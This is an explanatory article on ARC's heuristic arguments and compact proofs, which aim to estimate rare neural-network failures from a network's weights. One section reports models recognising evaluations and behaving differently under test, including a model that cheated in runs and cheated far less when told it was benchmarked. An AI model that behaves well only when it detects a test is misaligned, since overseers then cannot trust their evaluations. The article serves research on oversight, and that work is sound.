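# Heuristic arguments and surprise accounting: can they show what a neural network will do on inputs nobody has tested?

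## Why can't testing tell us what a network will do in rare situations?

A heuristic argument is a formal but revisable account of why a computation has some property. It is weaker than a proof because it treats parts of the computation as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them, and a later observation can overturn its conclusion. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has developed such arguments since 2022, mainly for use on neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. ARC hopes to use them to estimate how often a network would fail on inputs too rare to appear in any test. People ordinarily learn how a network behaves by running it many times and counting the results, so the case for heuristic arguments depends on where that method fails.

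### Running a network and averaging

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, combines them with its weights, and outputs another list of numbers. In a language model, the input numbers stand for pieces of text, and the output numbers are scores for each piece of text that might come next. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can read every one of them, but this explains very little about what the network does.

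The simplest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each resulting number, multiplies by the next matrix, and so on. The function is often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. An MLP with two hidden layers computes M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)), where φ(z) = max(z, 0).

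Suppose a toy MLP has two inputs and one hidden layer with two units. One unit computes x₁ − x₂, the other computes x₂ − x₁, and the network applies a ReLU to each and adds the results. For the input (2, 5), the units compute −3 and 3, the ReLU changes these to 0 and 3, and the output is 3. This network computes the distance between its two inputs, and a person can see why from the weights. The MLPs that ARC chose for a public contest have eight layers of 256 units and about half a million weights, and nobody can tell what they compute by reading those weights.

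Suppose someone wants the toy network's average output when both inputs come independently from the standard bell curve. The obvious method is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each, and average the results. The typical error of this sampling method is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √n, where n is the number of runs. Here the exact average is 2/√π, about 1.128, and the outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.85, so 100 runs typically miss by about 0.085 and 10,000 runs by about 0.0085. Each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs, which is slow, but sampling is hard to beat because the error formula has no term for the network's size or how it works.

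### What a clean test record shows

The same method can estimate how often a network fails, given a catastrophe detector, which is a function that labels each output catastrophic (1) or not (0). The average label is the failure rate, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) treats it as the quantity to estimate. If the true rate is one in a million, estimating it to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million runs, because the tester needs to see about a hundred failures.

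More often the tester sees none. The textbook margin of error is useless at that point, since it comes out as zero plus or minus zero, but a bound is still available. Let p be the unknown failure rate and let the n trials be independent. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

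(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, credits it to papers from 1981 and 1983 and describes the approximation as very accurate for large n. The rule has long been used in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed particularly at surgeons, warns against calling a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. After 30 operations without a complication, the complication rate could still be around 10%.

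For a network that passes 3,000 trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in a thousand. If the network then handles a million requests a day, it could still fail a thousand times a day. Three billion clean trials lower the bound to one in a billion, or at most about one failure every three years at the same volume. But at one second per trial, three billion trials take about 95 years of machine time. Many machines can share that work, but a trial in which an AI agent carries out an hour-long task takes 3,600 times as long.

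The derivation also assumes that the trials are random draws from the same distribution of inputs that the network will meet in use. If they are not, 3/n bounds the failure rate on the test inputs but not the rate in use.

### Averages, rare events and worst cases

How much testing is enough depends on the claim it has to support. For example, an assistant might answer customers' requests and be able to edit their files.

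"On requests like last month's, the assistant gives a correct answer 92% of the time" is a claim about an average over a distribution. Sampling estimates such averages well. Ten thousand random requests, graded correctly, are enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point.

"On requests like last month's, the assistant deletes files without permission less than once in a billion requests" is a bound on the probability of a rare event. That probability is still an average, this time of ones and zeros, so sampling can support the bound in principle, but it would take the three billion clean trials above.

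"There is no request on which the assistant deletes files without permission" is a worst-case claim, because it covers every possible input regardless of how likely each one is. An input of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of plain text, can take 2¹⁰⁰ values, or roughly 10³⁰. Trying them all at a billion runs a second would take about 40 trillion years. If exactly one of those inputs triggers the deletion, the average failure rate under uniform sampling is about 10⁻³⁰, and an estimate accurate to twenty decimal places would not reveal the problem. Establishing a worst-case claim requires a proof or some other argument that covers all inputs at once. ARC's estimates concern averages, including the very small averages that amount to rare-event bounds.

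### Failures that tests do not reach

Many failures are too rare for testing to find. A serious failure may require several unusual conditions at once, and if those conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe detector that fires only when three independent conditions are all true of the output, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and finding one by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which ARC says would take about 3 million runs. That figure is optimistic, because a million runs would turn up each condition only once on average. A decent estimate would need perhaps a hundred times more runs, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸. But multiplying gives the right answer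 only if the conditions really are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the product would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

Inputs that are rare in testing may become more common later, because people find new uses for a system and attackers look for inputs that the testers missed.

A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, and running more tests does not solve this problem. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to a Chinese news report on the publication, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of episodes in one pre-deployment test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

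A model that considers whether it is being tested may still answer the question wrongly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 somewhat older models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one; guessing earns 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, these scores measure how well they can recognize a test, not how often they do so unprompted.

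Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, raising it when the stated purpose was right and lowering it when it was wrong. A small experiment by the pseudonymous peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large and more worrying effect. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.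 peralice calls the work very tentative, but it is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line more or less told the model what the test was measuring.

The direction of the gap hardly matters for the rule of three, because either way the test inputs no longer represent real ones. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests as tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other 300 provide information about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test. If it shows no failures on those, the bound on its failure rate there is 3/300, or 1%, ten times the 0.1% the tester believes. If it recognises all 3,000, there is no bound. The tester usually cannot tell which situation applies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced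 awareness of being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misbehaviour tied to particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

### A promise that comes due once

Both difficulties apply to what we can call a committed choice, an action that an agent has promised or threatened to take if a stated situation arises. Suppose an AI agent that buys components for a manufacturer promises to pay a supplier the agreed price even if the market collapses before delivery. The supplier builds a new production line because of this promise, and wants to know whether the agent would pay after a collapse.

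The agent's record on ordinary purchases is an average over situations in which it had little to lose by keeping its word. The collapse may happen only once, or never. Evidence about threats is even scarcer, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, so there is no record of what the agent would have done. The supplier could try to stage a collapse, but a convincing one needs fake prices, news and correspondence that all agree with each other, and a capable model may notice inconsistencies. Even 3,000 rehearsals in which the agent kept its word would only bound the rate at which it breaks its word in rehearsals.

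ARC's alternative is to analyse the network's weights. When it announced its contest, ARC said it wants to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situations. It also noted that a highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots", the temptations that testers stage. Analysing the weights requires no staging and gives the network no chance to react.

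ARC has changed its approach to heuristic arguments several times. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, its 2022 paper, posed the problem of making these arguments formal and took some first steps towards solving it. In 2024 ARC introduced surprise accounting, which scores an explanation by adding the bits needed to state it to the bits of surprise that remain in the behaviour afterwards. ARC described this as an informal framework with many missing details. In 2025 it turned to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is possible, given a suitable short explanation. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, returned as executive director in 2026 to pursue explanations of this kind for trained networks and to use them to detect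 misaligned behaviour.

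## Why not prove how the network behaves?

A trained network is a fixed formula, so its behaviour is a mathematical fact that someone could in principle prove. Each guarantee in this section is a lower bound, b, on the network's average score (here, its accuracy) over a stated distribution of inputs.

Two proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy require no insight into how it works. The first runs the network on every possible input and records the arithmetic. This gives the exact accuracy, but the length of the proof multiplies with every symbol added to the input. The second states that accuracy cannot be below 0%, which takes one line and holds for every network but is useless. Jason Gross, a researcher in software verification, described a compromise to Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. If the network is checked on half the inputs and gets them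 all right, its accuracy must be at least 50%. A proof that achieves a better trade-off between length and tightness has to use some knowledge of how the network works.

### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. ARC helped fund the project and starts its argument against proof from the results.

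The network takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with only one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. An attention head gives each input item a share of attention, then passes on a blend of the items in those proportions. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and a computer can run the network on all of them in about a minute. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average they got 99.92% of inputs right.

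The team worked out the network's method by inspecting its weights. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 12, 7, 40 and 38, the network gives 40 nearly twelve times as much attention as 38, and almost none to 12 and 7. It then outputs the number that got most of the attention. Other parts of the network hardly matter. One is a direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention. Another adjusts attention according to a number's place in the list. When the team deleted that part, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

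Each proof combines a program with a pen-and-paper argument. The program computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and the argument shows that the bound holds for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in one run of the program, which measures the work of checking the proof but not the considerable work of finding it.

The team devised 102 proof strategies. The one they call cubic uses a theorem about networks of this kind. For the earlier input 12, 7, 40, 38, the theorem implies that the network is right if it is right on every list made only of 40s, 12s and a final 38, and on every list made only of 40s, 7s and a final 38. The program therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, so the number of cases scales with 64 cubed instead of 64 to the fourth power. The sub-cubic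 proofs avoid checking every triple by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for the whole group. This works because the network's attention to a number depends almost entirely on the number's size.

| Proof (lists of four) | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention matrices not multiplied out | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

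The last two are about equally long here, and their lengths grow at the same overall rate because both still require multiplying out the matrices that copy the chosen number to the output. Only the work for attention grows more slowly in the last one.

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage is even greater on longer inputs. For lists of 20 numbers, checking every input would take around 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

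Gross and colleagues also measured how much understanding each proof used, by counting the values it has to look up by brute force instead of deriving from a description of the network. The exhaustive proof has about 2³⁰ of these, the cubic proof 2¹⁴, and the shorter ones 2¹² or 2¹³. The parts of the proof that the team could not shorten, such as the part about copying the chosen number to the output, also seemed to be the parts they understood least. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for the copies of the network that the simplified description fitted best. The evidence is correlational and comes from one toy task, but it all suggests that better understanding gives shorter proofs.

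However, across all the strategies, more understanding went with worse bounds. This is because the shortest proofs rely most on the simplified description, and a proof must allow for the error that each simplification could introduce.

### How small errors ruin a guarantee

A simplified description replaces a matrix of weights with a simple pattern plus leftovers, which are small and look like noise. Suppose 100 leftovers feed into one result, each adding or subtracting 1. If their signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 10 in size. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can show that the signs don't line up, and showing that usually requires the computation that the simplification was meant to avoid.

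The attention scores in the max-of-four network come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the leading patterns from each matrix in the copy they examined most closely, and asked how much the remainders could shift the comparison between two numbers. The true shift is at most 1.85. A difference of one between the numbers contributes about 7 on the same scale, so the remainders cannot make the network score 39 above 40.

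Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices. A method that multiplies only some of them takes less computation and gives a bound of 5.67. One that never multiplies them gives 97, and a cruder standard method gives 2,732. With a bound of 97, the proof can guarantee that attention ranks two numbers correctly only if they are about 14 apart. In otherwise similar proofs about the same network, loosening the bound from 5.67 to 97 lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

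Parts of the network that contribute almost nothing to the output can cause as much trouble for a proof. The direct path is one such part, but the proof still has to bound it. When the team bounded it with the crudest of their low-compute methods, the guarantee fell from about 70% to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

All this happened in a one-layer network. If worst-case reasoning inflated the error just fourfold at each layer, ten layers would inflate it about a million times. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, describes this as the basic problem with provable guarantees, which must cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that are incidental to what it does. In ARC's example from image recognition, one unit detects curves and feeds a later unit that also detects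 them. Proving that the second responds when the first does would require ruling out any other unit that cancels the signal. Researchers who study such circuits normally assume there is no such unit until someone finds one.

### Why an absence of structure is hard to prove

Proving that there is no pattern requires ruling out every possible one, whereas showing a single pattern is enough to prove that one exists.

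The digits of π are the standard example. Nobody knows a reason for any digit to appear more often than the others, so the natural guess is that each makes up a tenth of the digits in the long run. Computing more digits can't settle this, because a bias could appear later. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, March 2025) lists the claim among those that mathematicians strongly believe but have not proved.

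Such lists now go out of date quickly. A later ARC overview of its research discusses a function that labels a whole number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The labels look like coin flips. The overview notes that mathematicians can prove the two labels are equally common in the long run, so an absence of structure is sometimes provable. It says the labels' independence is unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis implies that the labels' running total stays about as small as coin flips would make it, which is a weaker claim than full independence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof consists of millions of lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, and that experts could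 not make sense of Alpöge's written outline. Yet the function takes only one sentence to define. A large network has a vast number of accidental interactions, and there is no reason to expect one theorem to cover them all, so AI that is good at finding proofs will not help if no short proof exists.

Cryptographic hash functions are closer to networks, since they too are long computations with many steps. A hash function scrambles its input into a string of, say, 256 bits. If we treat those bits as random, one input in 1,024 should give a string that starts with ten zeros, and ARC would not expect any explanation to improve on treating the output as random. Proving that fraction for a particular function is hard, because there are too many inputs to run them all and the designers tried to leave no pattern that a shorter argument could use.

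The same difficulty arises inside networks. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so signals stored along them barely interfere. The obvious way to confirm this for 10,000 particular directions is to compare every pair, which takes about 50 million comparisons. Gross told Filan that a substantially faster check would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless one picks the directions systematically instead of at random.

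### Estimating the error instead

Along with its comments on the paper, ARC released Gabriel Wu's draft *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024), which analyzes the same kind of network on lists of ten numbers. The calculation roughly follows the cubic proof, but Wu uses a best guess for errors where the proof assumes the worst. For example, the attention on the largest number depends on a sum of nine terms, one for each of the other numbers. Wu treats these terms as independent draws from the same distribution and calculates the distribution of their sum. The draft handles the network's final scores similarly. The estimate takes about three seconds to compute.

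For a heavily trained network whose true accuracy was 99.990%, Wu's estimate was 99.992%. For lists of ten, the proofs in Gross and colleagues guarantee at least 91.4% (cubic) and 67.4% (sub-cubic), while the true average is 99.88%. The comparison is loose because Wu used only lists without repeats and measured the probability the network assigns to the right answer instead of counting right answers. But these differences in setup are unlikely to explain much of the gap between an error of 0.002 percentage points and a shortfall of more than eight.

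The result is less impressive as a failure rate, because the estimate of 8 in 100,000 was a fifth below the true rate of 10 in 100,000. Wu also ran a harder test on 100 altered networks, made by adding random noise to every weight. The estimated accuracy of these networks was about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, and overestimating accuracy is the worse error for safety. The estimate also depended on how many typical values represented each distribution. Wu used ten, and using more consistently lowered the estimate.

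Wu gave up the guarantee to get this closeness. A correct proof ensures that the network's accuracy is no lower than the bound, but the accuracy could be well below Wu's estimate, and the calculation doesn't show by how much. The estimate would be off if the nine terms tended to rise and fall together, which a proof would already have allowed for. Wu could tell that the estimate was close only by also running the network, which doesn't help with failures too rare to sample. Wu acknowledges in a later thesis that such estimates often come without provable bounds on their quality. Instead of certainty, ARC hopes to search for structure so thoroughly that little remains that could overturn the conclusion.

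### The case for proof

A proof covers every input in its stated domain, including inputs no tester would think of. The person relying on it doesn't have to trust its author. In the earlier example of the supplier and the purchasing agent, the supplier could rerun the program on the agent's weights and check the argument, even if the manufacturer had written both. No heuristic estimate currently offers this.

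A bound on average accuracy is much weaker than a guarantee about rare failures. The cubic proof for lists of four leaves 4.7% of inputs unaccounted for, about 60 times the true failure rate. Someone willing to trust random sampling could run the network on 10,000 random inputs and estimate its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points. Gross told Filan that the same proof strategies also apply to the claim that no bad input exists, because they already bound the worst case within each group of inputs. But he said the bounds might get much worse.

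Gross still defends proofs, and as of March 2025 he had met nothing that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling them up. Nine months earlier, ARC had called provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal because "the notion of proof is too strict". Much of the disagreement is about whether it is acceptable to change the network. ARC wants to explain networks as training leaves them, while Gross was advising projects that retrain a network to suppress its noise, so that there is less to bound. He conceded that retraining can't remove noise that comes from parts doing useful work elsewhere. For those parts, he suggested rearranging the network so that what happens to work on average works systematically. His case seems to depend on whether a large network could keep its abilities after such a change, which is an open question.

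He was also trying to build proofs from crosscoders, small auxiliary networks that describe the activity of all a network's layers as a combination of a few recurring features. If that description were exact, he could calculate the network's accuracy from the features alone. Because it is approximate, the proof has to bound the error and how much it can grow on its way to the output, which brings back the worst-case problem.

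Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) list extensions of compact proofs to MLPs and to networks trained on the mathematics of groups, and give heuristic arguments as one possible way to deal with the noise. Other work uses the proofs mainly to judge explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because a good explanation should yield a short proof with a tight bound. Gross said that his own project began as an attempt to get guarantees and shifted toward the same use. Some people who want guarantees are still interested in the method. In February 2026, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars posted a talk on it by Louis Jaburi, with two papers from 2024 as the readings.

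Compact proofs can go only as far as people's understanding of networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, meant as hard cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks fully. Limited understanding is a problem for ARC's heuristic arguments too. They don't have to prove that the unexplained parts of a network are harmless, but somebody still has to find the structure that matters.

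## What is a heuristic argument?

Mathematicians often use heuristic arguments to estimate quantities that they can't calculate exactly or bound with a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could reason in the same way. The mathematician Terence Tao had described this kind of reasoning in much the same terms in 2012, but it had no exact rules.

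### Multiplying probabilities

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About one number in ln N is prime near a large number N, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is one in 9.2, or about 11%, near 10,000. Calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard, but if the two events are unrelated, we can multiply their probabilities to get about 1.2%. That would give about 1.2 twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100.

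This step uses the presumption of independence. When we have estimates for the probabilities of two events and know nothing about how the events are related, we multiply the estimates to estimate the probability that both happen. Likewise, if E[X] is the average of X, the default guess for E[XY] is E[X] · E[Y].

The same calculation for x and x + 1 predicts about 1.2 pairs in that interval. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only consecutive primes are 2 and 3, and the estimate has to drop to zero. For twin primes, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other small divisors make a twin somewhat less likely, and all the known relations together raise the estimate by about 30%, to 1.6 pairs. The interval actually contains four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091.

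The gap between 1.6 and 4 may be due to chance. If twin pairs fell at random at the estimated rate, about 7% of such intervals would contain four or more. A missed relation is more serious, because it can change an estimate completely and the calculated probabilities don't allow for it. For example, the naive calculation gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, even though 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

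Some relations are hard to spot. Multiplying probabilities predicts that the equation a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which had a 5% chance of happening by luck. The real reason is that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, through a formula that turns any solution into a larger one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. Taking this relation into account lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0. The same method of multiplying probabilities correctly predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has solutions, although Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it had none. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988.

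Wu gives an example in which the estimate improves in stages. A completed Sudoku grid has each digit once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. Treating all 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Counting exactly how many ways the boxes can be filled, and treating only the 18 row and column conditions as independent, raises this to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. The second estimate is still far too low because the conditions on neighbouring rows are strongly related, as are those on neighbouring columns. Counting exactly how many ways a whole strip of three boxes can be filled, and assuming only that the row conditions as a group are independent of the column conditions, gives an estimate within 1% of the true number.

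### An algorithm that takes explanations

Christiano, Neyman and Xu are looking for an algorithm they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of heuristic arguments about Y, and returns a best guess at Y's value. In later notation, this guess is written G(Y | π₁, ..., πₙ), where G stands for "guesser" and each π is a heuristic argument, also called an explanation.

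ARC compares G to a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Neither program looks for arguments itself, so the quality of its output depends on the arguments people supply. But a proof checker can't establish a statement until it receives a valid proof, and no later argument can change that result. G always returns an estimate, even with no explanations, and any new explanation can overturn it. G takes a set of explanations because it has to combine them when one person finds a reason to raise the estimate and another finds a reason to lower it.

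Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with digits of square roots. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating any roots, the best guess for each digit is the average of 0 to 9, which is 4.5. Let π₁₀₁ be a calculation showing that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, and π₁₀₂ one showing that the sixth digit of √102 is 4. Then G should behave like this:

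G(Y) = 20 × 4.5 = 90

G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5

G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) = 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90

Given all twenty calculations, G returns the exact sum, 78. Explanations can also be partial. If an explanation shows only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, the sixth decimal digit could be 5, 6, 7 or 8, and G should count it as the average, 6.5.

G does not use the known digits to predict the rest. If the first ten had all been 9, it would still count each of the others as 4.5, whereas a statistician would start to expect more 9s. The definition of a heuristic estimator allows that kind of inference, and even sampling. Christiano, Neyman and Xu prefer estimators that work forward from the definition of a quantity, because they want to learn why the quantity has the value it does. They accept that good reasoning in practice needs both approaches.

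### A relation inside a network

Suppose a network has one input, z, drawn from the standard bell curve, and two units, a = max(z, 0) and b = max(−z, 0). Each unit has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If the units were independent, the average of a · b would be 0.399², or about 0.159. But at least one unit is zero for any z, so the product is always 0.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here it is 0 − 0.159 = −0.159. An explanation that includes this covariance corrects the estimate to 0.159 − 0.159 = 0.

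Covariance matters even in an MLP, whose units add their inputs instead of multiplying them. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes c = max(a − b, 0). Since a − b is z, c always equals a, and its true average is 0.399. To estimate that average from the first layer, we need the variance of a − b. The variance of a and of b is 0.341 each. If they were independent, the variance of a − b would be 0.682, and its standard deviation would be 0.826. Treating a − b as bell-shaped then gives c an average of 0.826 × 0.399, or about 0.329. Including the covariance raises the variance of a − b to 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, and the estimate becomes 0.399, which is exactly right.

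### Working through a network layer by layer

Christiano, Neyman and Xu turn this kind of calculation into general procedures for computations made of additions and multiplications. One of these, mean propagation, keeps only an estimated average for each step. It adds the averages at an addition, which is exact, and multiplies them at a multiplication, which assumes independence. That assumption can make the estimate poor. For example, the input z above has average 0, so mean propagation estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, when it is 1.

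Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of each step and the covariance of each pair of steps. To calculate the average of a product, it adds the covariance of the two factors to the product of their averages. It can only estimate how the product varies with a third quantity, and it does so by assuming that the two factors and the third quantity are jointly normal, meaning that together they follow a multidimensional bell curve.

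The same idea works for a layer of an MLP. Let μ be the list of averages of the layer's inputs and Σ the table of their covariances. Multiplying the inputs by a weight matrix W turns these into Wμ and WΣWᵀ, which is exact. The ReLU is where the approximation comes in. If a unit has average m and standard deviation s before the ReLU, and its distribution is normal, its average afterwards is

m · Φ(m/s) + s · f(m/s),

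where f is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. Similar formulas give the new covariances, and the procedure moves on to the next layer.

Wu places covariance propagation in a wider class called deduction-projection estimators. These estimators describe the numbers in each layer by a distribution from a simple family. The deduction step computes how the next layer changes that distribution. The result is usually too complicated to carry forward, so the projection step replaces it with a close match from the simple family. If that family is the set of normal distributions, the closest match has the same averages and covariances as the deduced distribution, and the projection discards everything else about it.

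That loss causes errors. In the network above, a + b equals the absolute value of z, so it is never negative. Its average is 0.798 and its variance is 0.363, but a bell curve with those values is below zero about 9% of the time. Another ReLU would leave a + b unchanged, but the formula sets the negative part of the bell curve to zero, which raises the estimated average to 0.824.

Larger errors can build up across layers. Suppose the first layer passes on its input x and a scrambled bit computed from x, much like one bit of a hash. The second layer recomputes the bit from x and outputs 1 if the two copies match, which they always do. But a simple family of distributions can't represent the relation between x and a well-scrambled bit, so the projection discards that relation, and the estimator predicts that the copies match only half the time. A better description would have to cover both layers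 at once.

Presuming independence can also give a good estimate of typical behaviour and a bad one of rare events. Christiano, Neyman and Xu imagine 15 billiard balls that start on the left half of a frictionless table, moving in random directions. Describing all their positions and velocities exactly takes 60 numbers. If the balls are presumed independent, it is enough to track the distribution of four numbers for a single ball. This simpler calculation correctly predicts that after 20 seconds each ball is about equally likely to be on either side, but it wrongly predicts that any remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially. If all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down, in separate columns, they never collide and they stay on the left. The chance that they are all still on the left for this reason at time t shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, so in the long run this case accounts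 for most of the bias. Estimates of a network's rare failures could go wrong in the same way, if the main cause of the failures is a pattern that hardly affects the average.

### What should G satisfy?

The procedures above are specific estimators with known faults. To say what a good general estimator would be, Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that G should have:

| Property | What it requires |
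| --- | --- |
| Constants | The estimate of a constant is the constant itself. |
| Linearity | G(aX + bY) = a · G(X) + b · G(Y), for constants a and b and the same explanations throughout. |
| Respect for proofs | Any proof that Y ≥ 0 can serve as an explanation that keeps the estimate of Y at 0 or above, whatever other explanations G gets. |
| Irrelevant explanations | An explanation that has no bearing on Y leaves the estimate of Y unchanged. |
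| Order and repetition | Rearranging or repeating explanations changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | If no explanation relates X to Y, then G(XY) = G(X) · G(Y). |

The requirements about irrelevance and independence are informal, because the paper doesn't define exactly when an explanation is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities. In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

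Their best attempt has all of these properties except respect for proofs. It extends covariance propagation to relations among three or more quantities, and it saves time by tracking only the relations listed in an explanation. For example, a layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs, and an explanation might include only the few hundred whose covariances matter. The method treats the other covariances as zero.

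Setting unlisted covariances to zero can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and an explanation lists a covariance of 0.9 for X and Y and 0.9 for Y and Z, but none for X and Z. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. The natural repair here is to guess a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for X and Z, since both closely follow Y. This raises the estimate to 0.42. For relations among larger groups of variables, the authors know of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computing time. They also reject the crude fix of replacing negative estimates with zero, because it throws away information and can break linearity.

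Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives a method that achieves both linearity and respect for proofs for circuits made of logic gates such as AND and OR. The method finds a set of estimates that fits every proof it has received. Usually many sets fit, and its choice among them is arbitrary. Taking the centre of the possible range instead can let irrelevant facts change the estimates. For example, with no information about three circuits, the central estimate is that each outputs 1 half the time. If we then add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 only when the other three all do, along with some facts about it that would hold whatever the three circuits were, the central estimate for each of the three rises from 1/2 to 14/25, even though these facts are no evidence about them.

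The thesis also contains a proof that, unless P = PP, no efficient estimator can be linear, respect proofs, and meet the seemingly reasonable requirement that estimated probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If P = PP, it would be easy to count the solutions to a huge range of hard puzzles, and hardly any theorist expects this to be true.

The proof uses a formula made of k clauses, each of which fails on one input in eight. G receives a proof that the formula holds on (7/8)ᵏ of all inputs, and 8k short proofs that the formula is false whenever a particular clause fails. By linearity, G's estimate for a group of inputs is the average of its estimates for the members. No estimate can be negative, so every input on which a clause fails must get an estimate of exactly 0. No estimate can exceed 1, so the remaining inputs can reach the right total only if each gets exactly 1. G would therefore be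 correct on every input, and by linearity its estimates would give an exact count of solutions, which nobody expects an efficient algorithm to produce.

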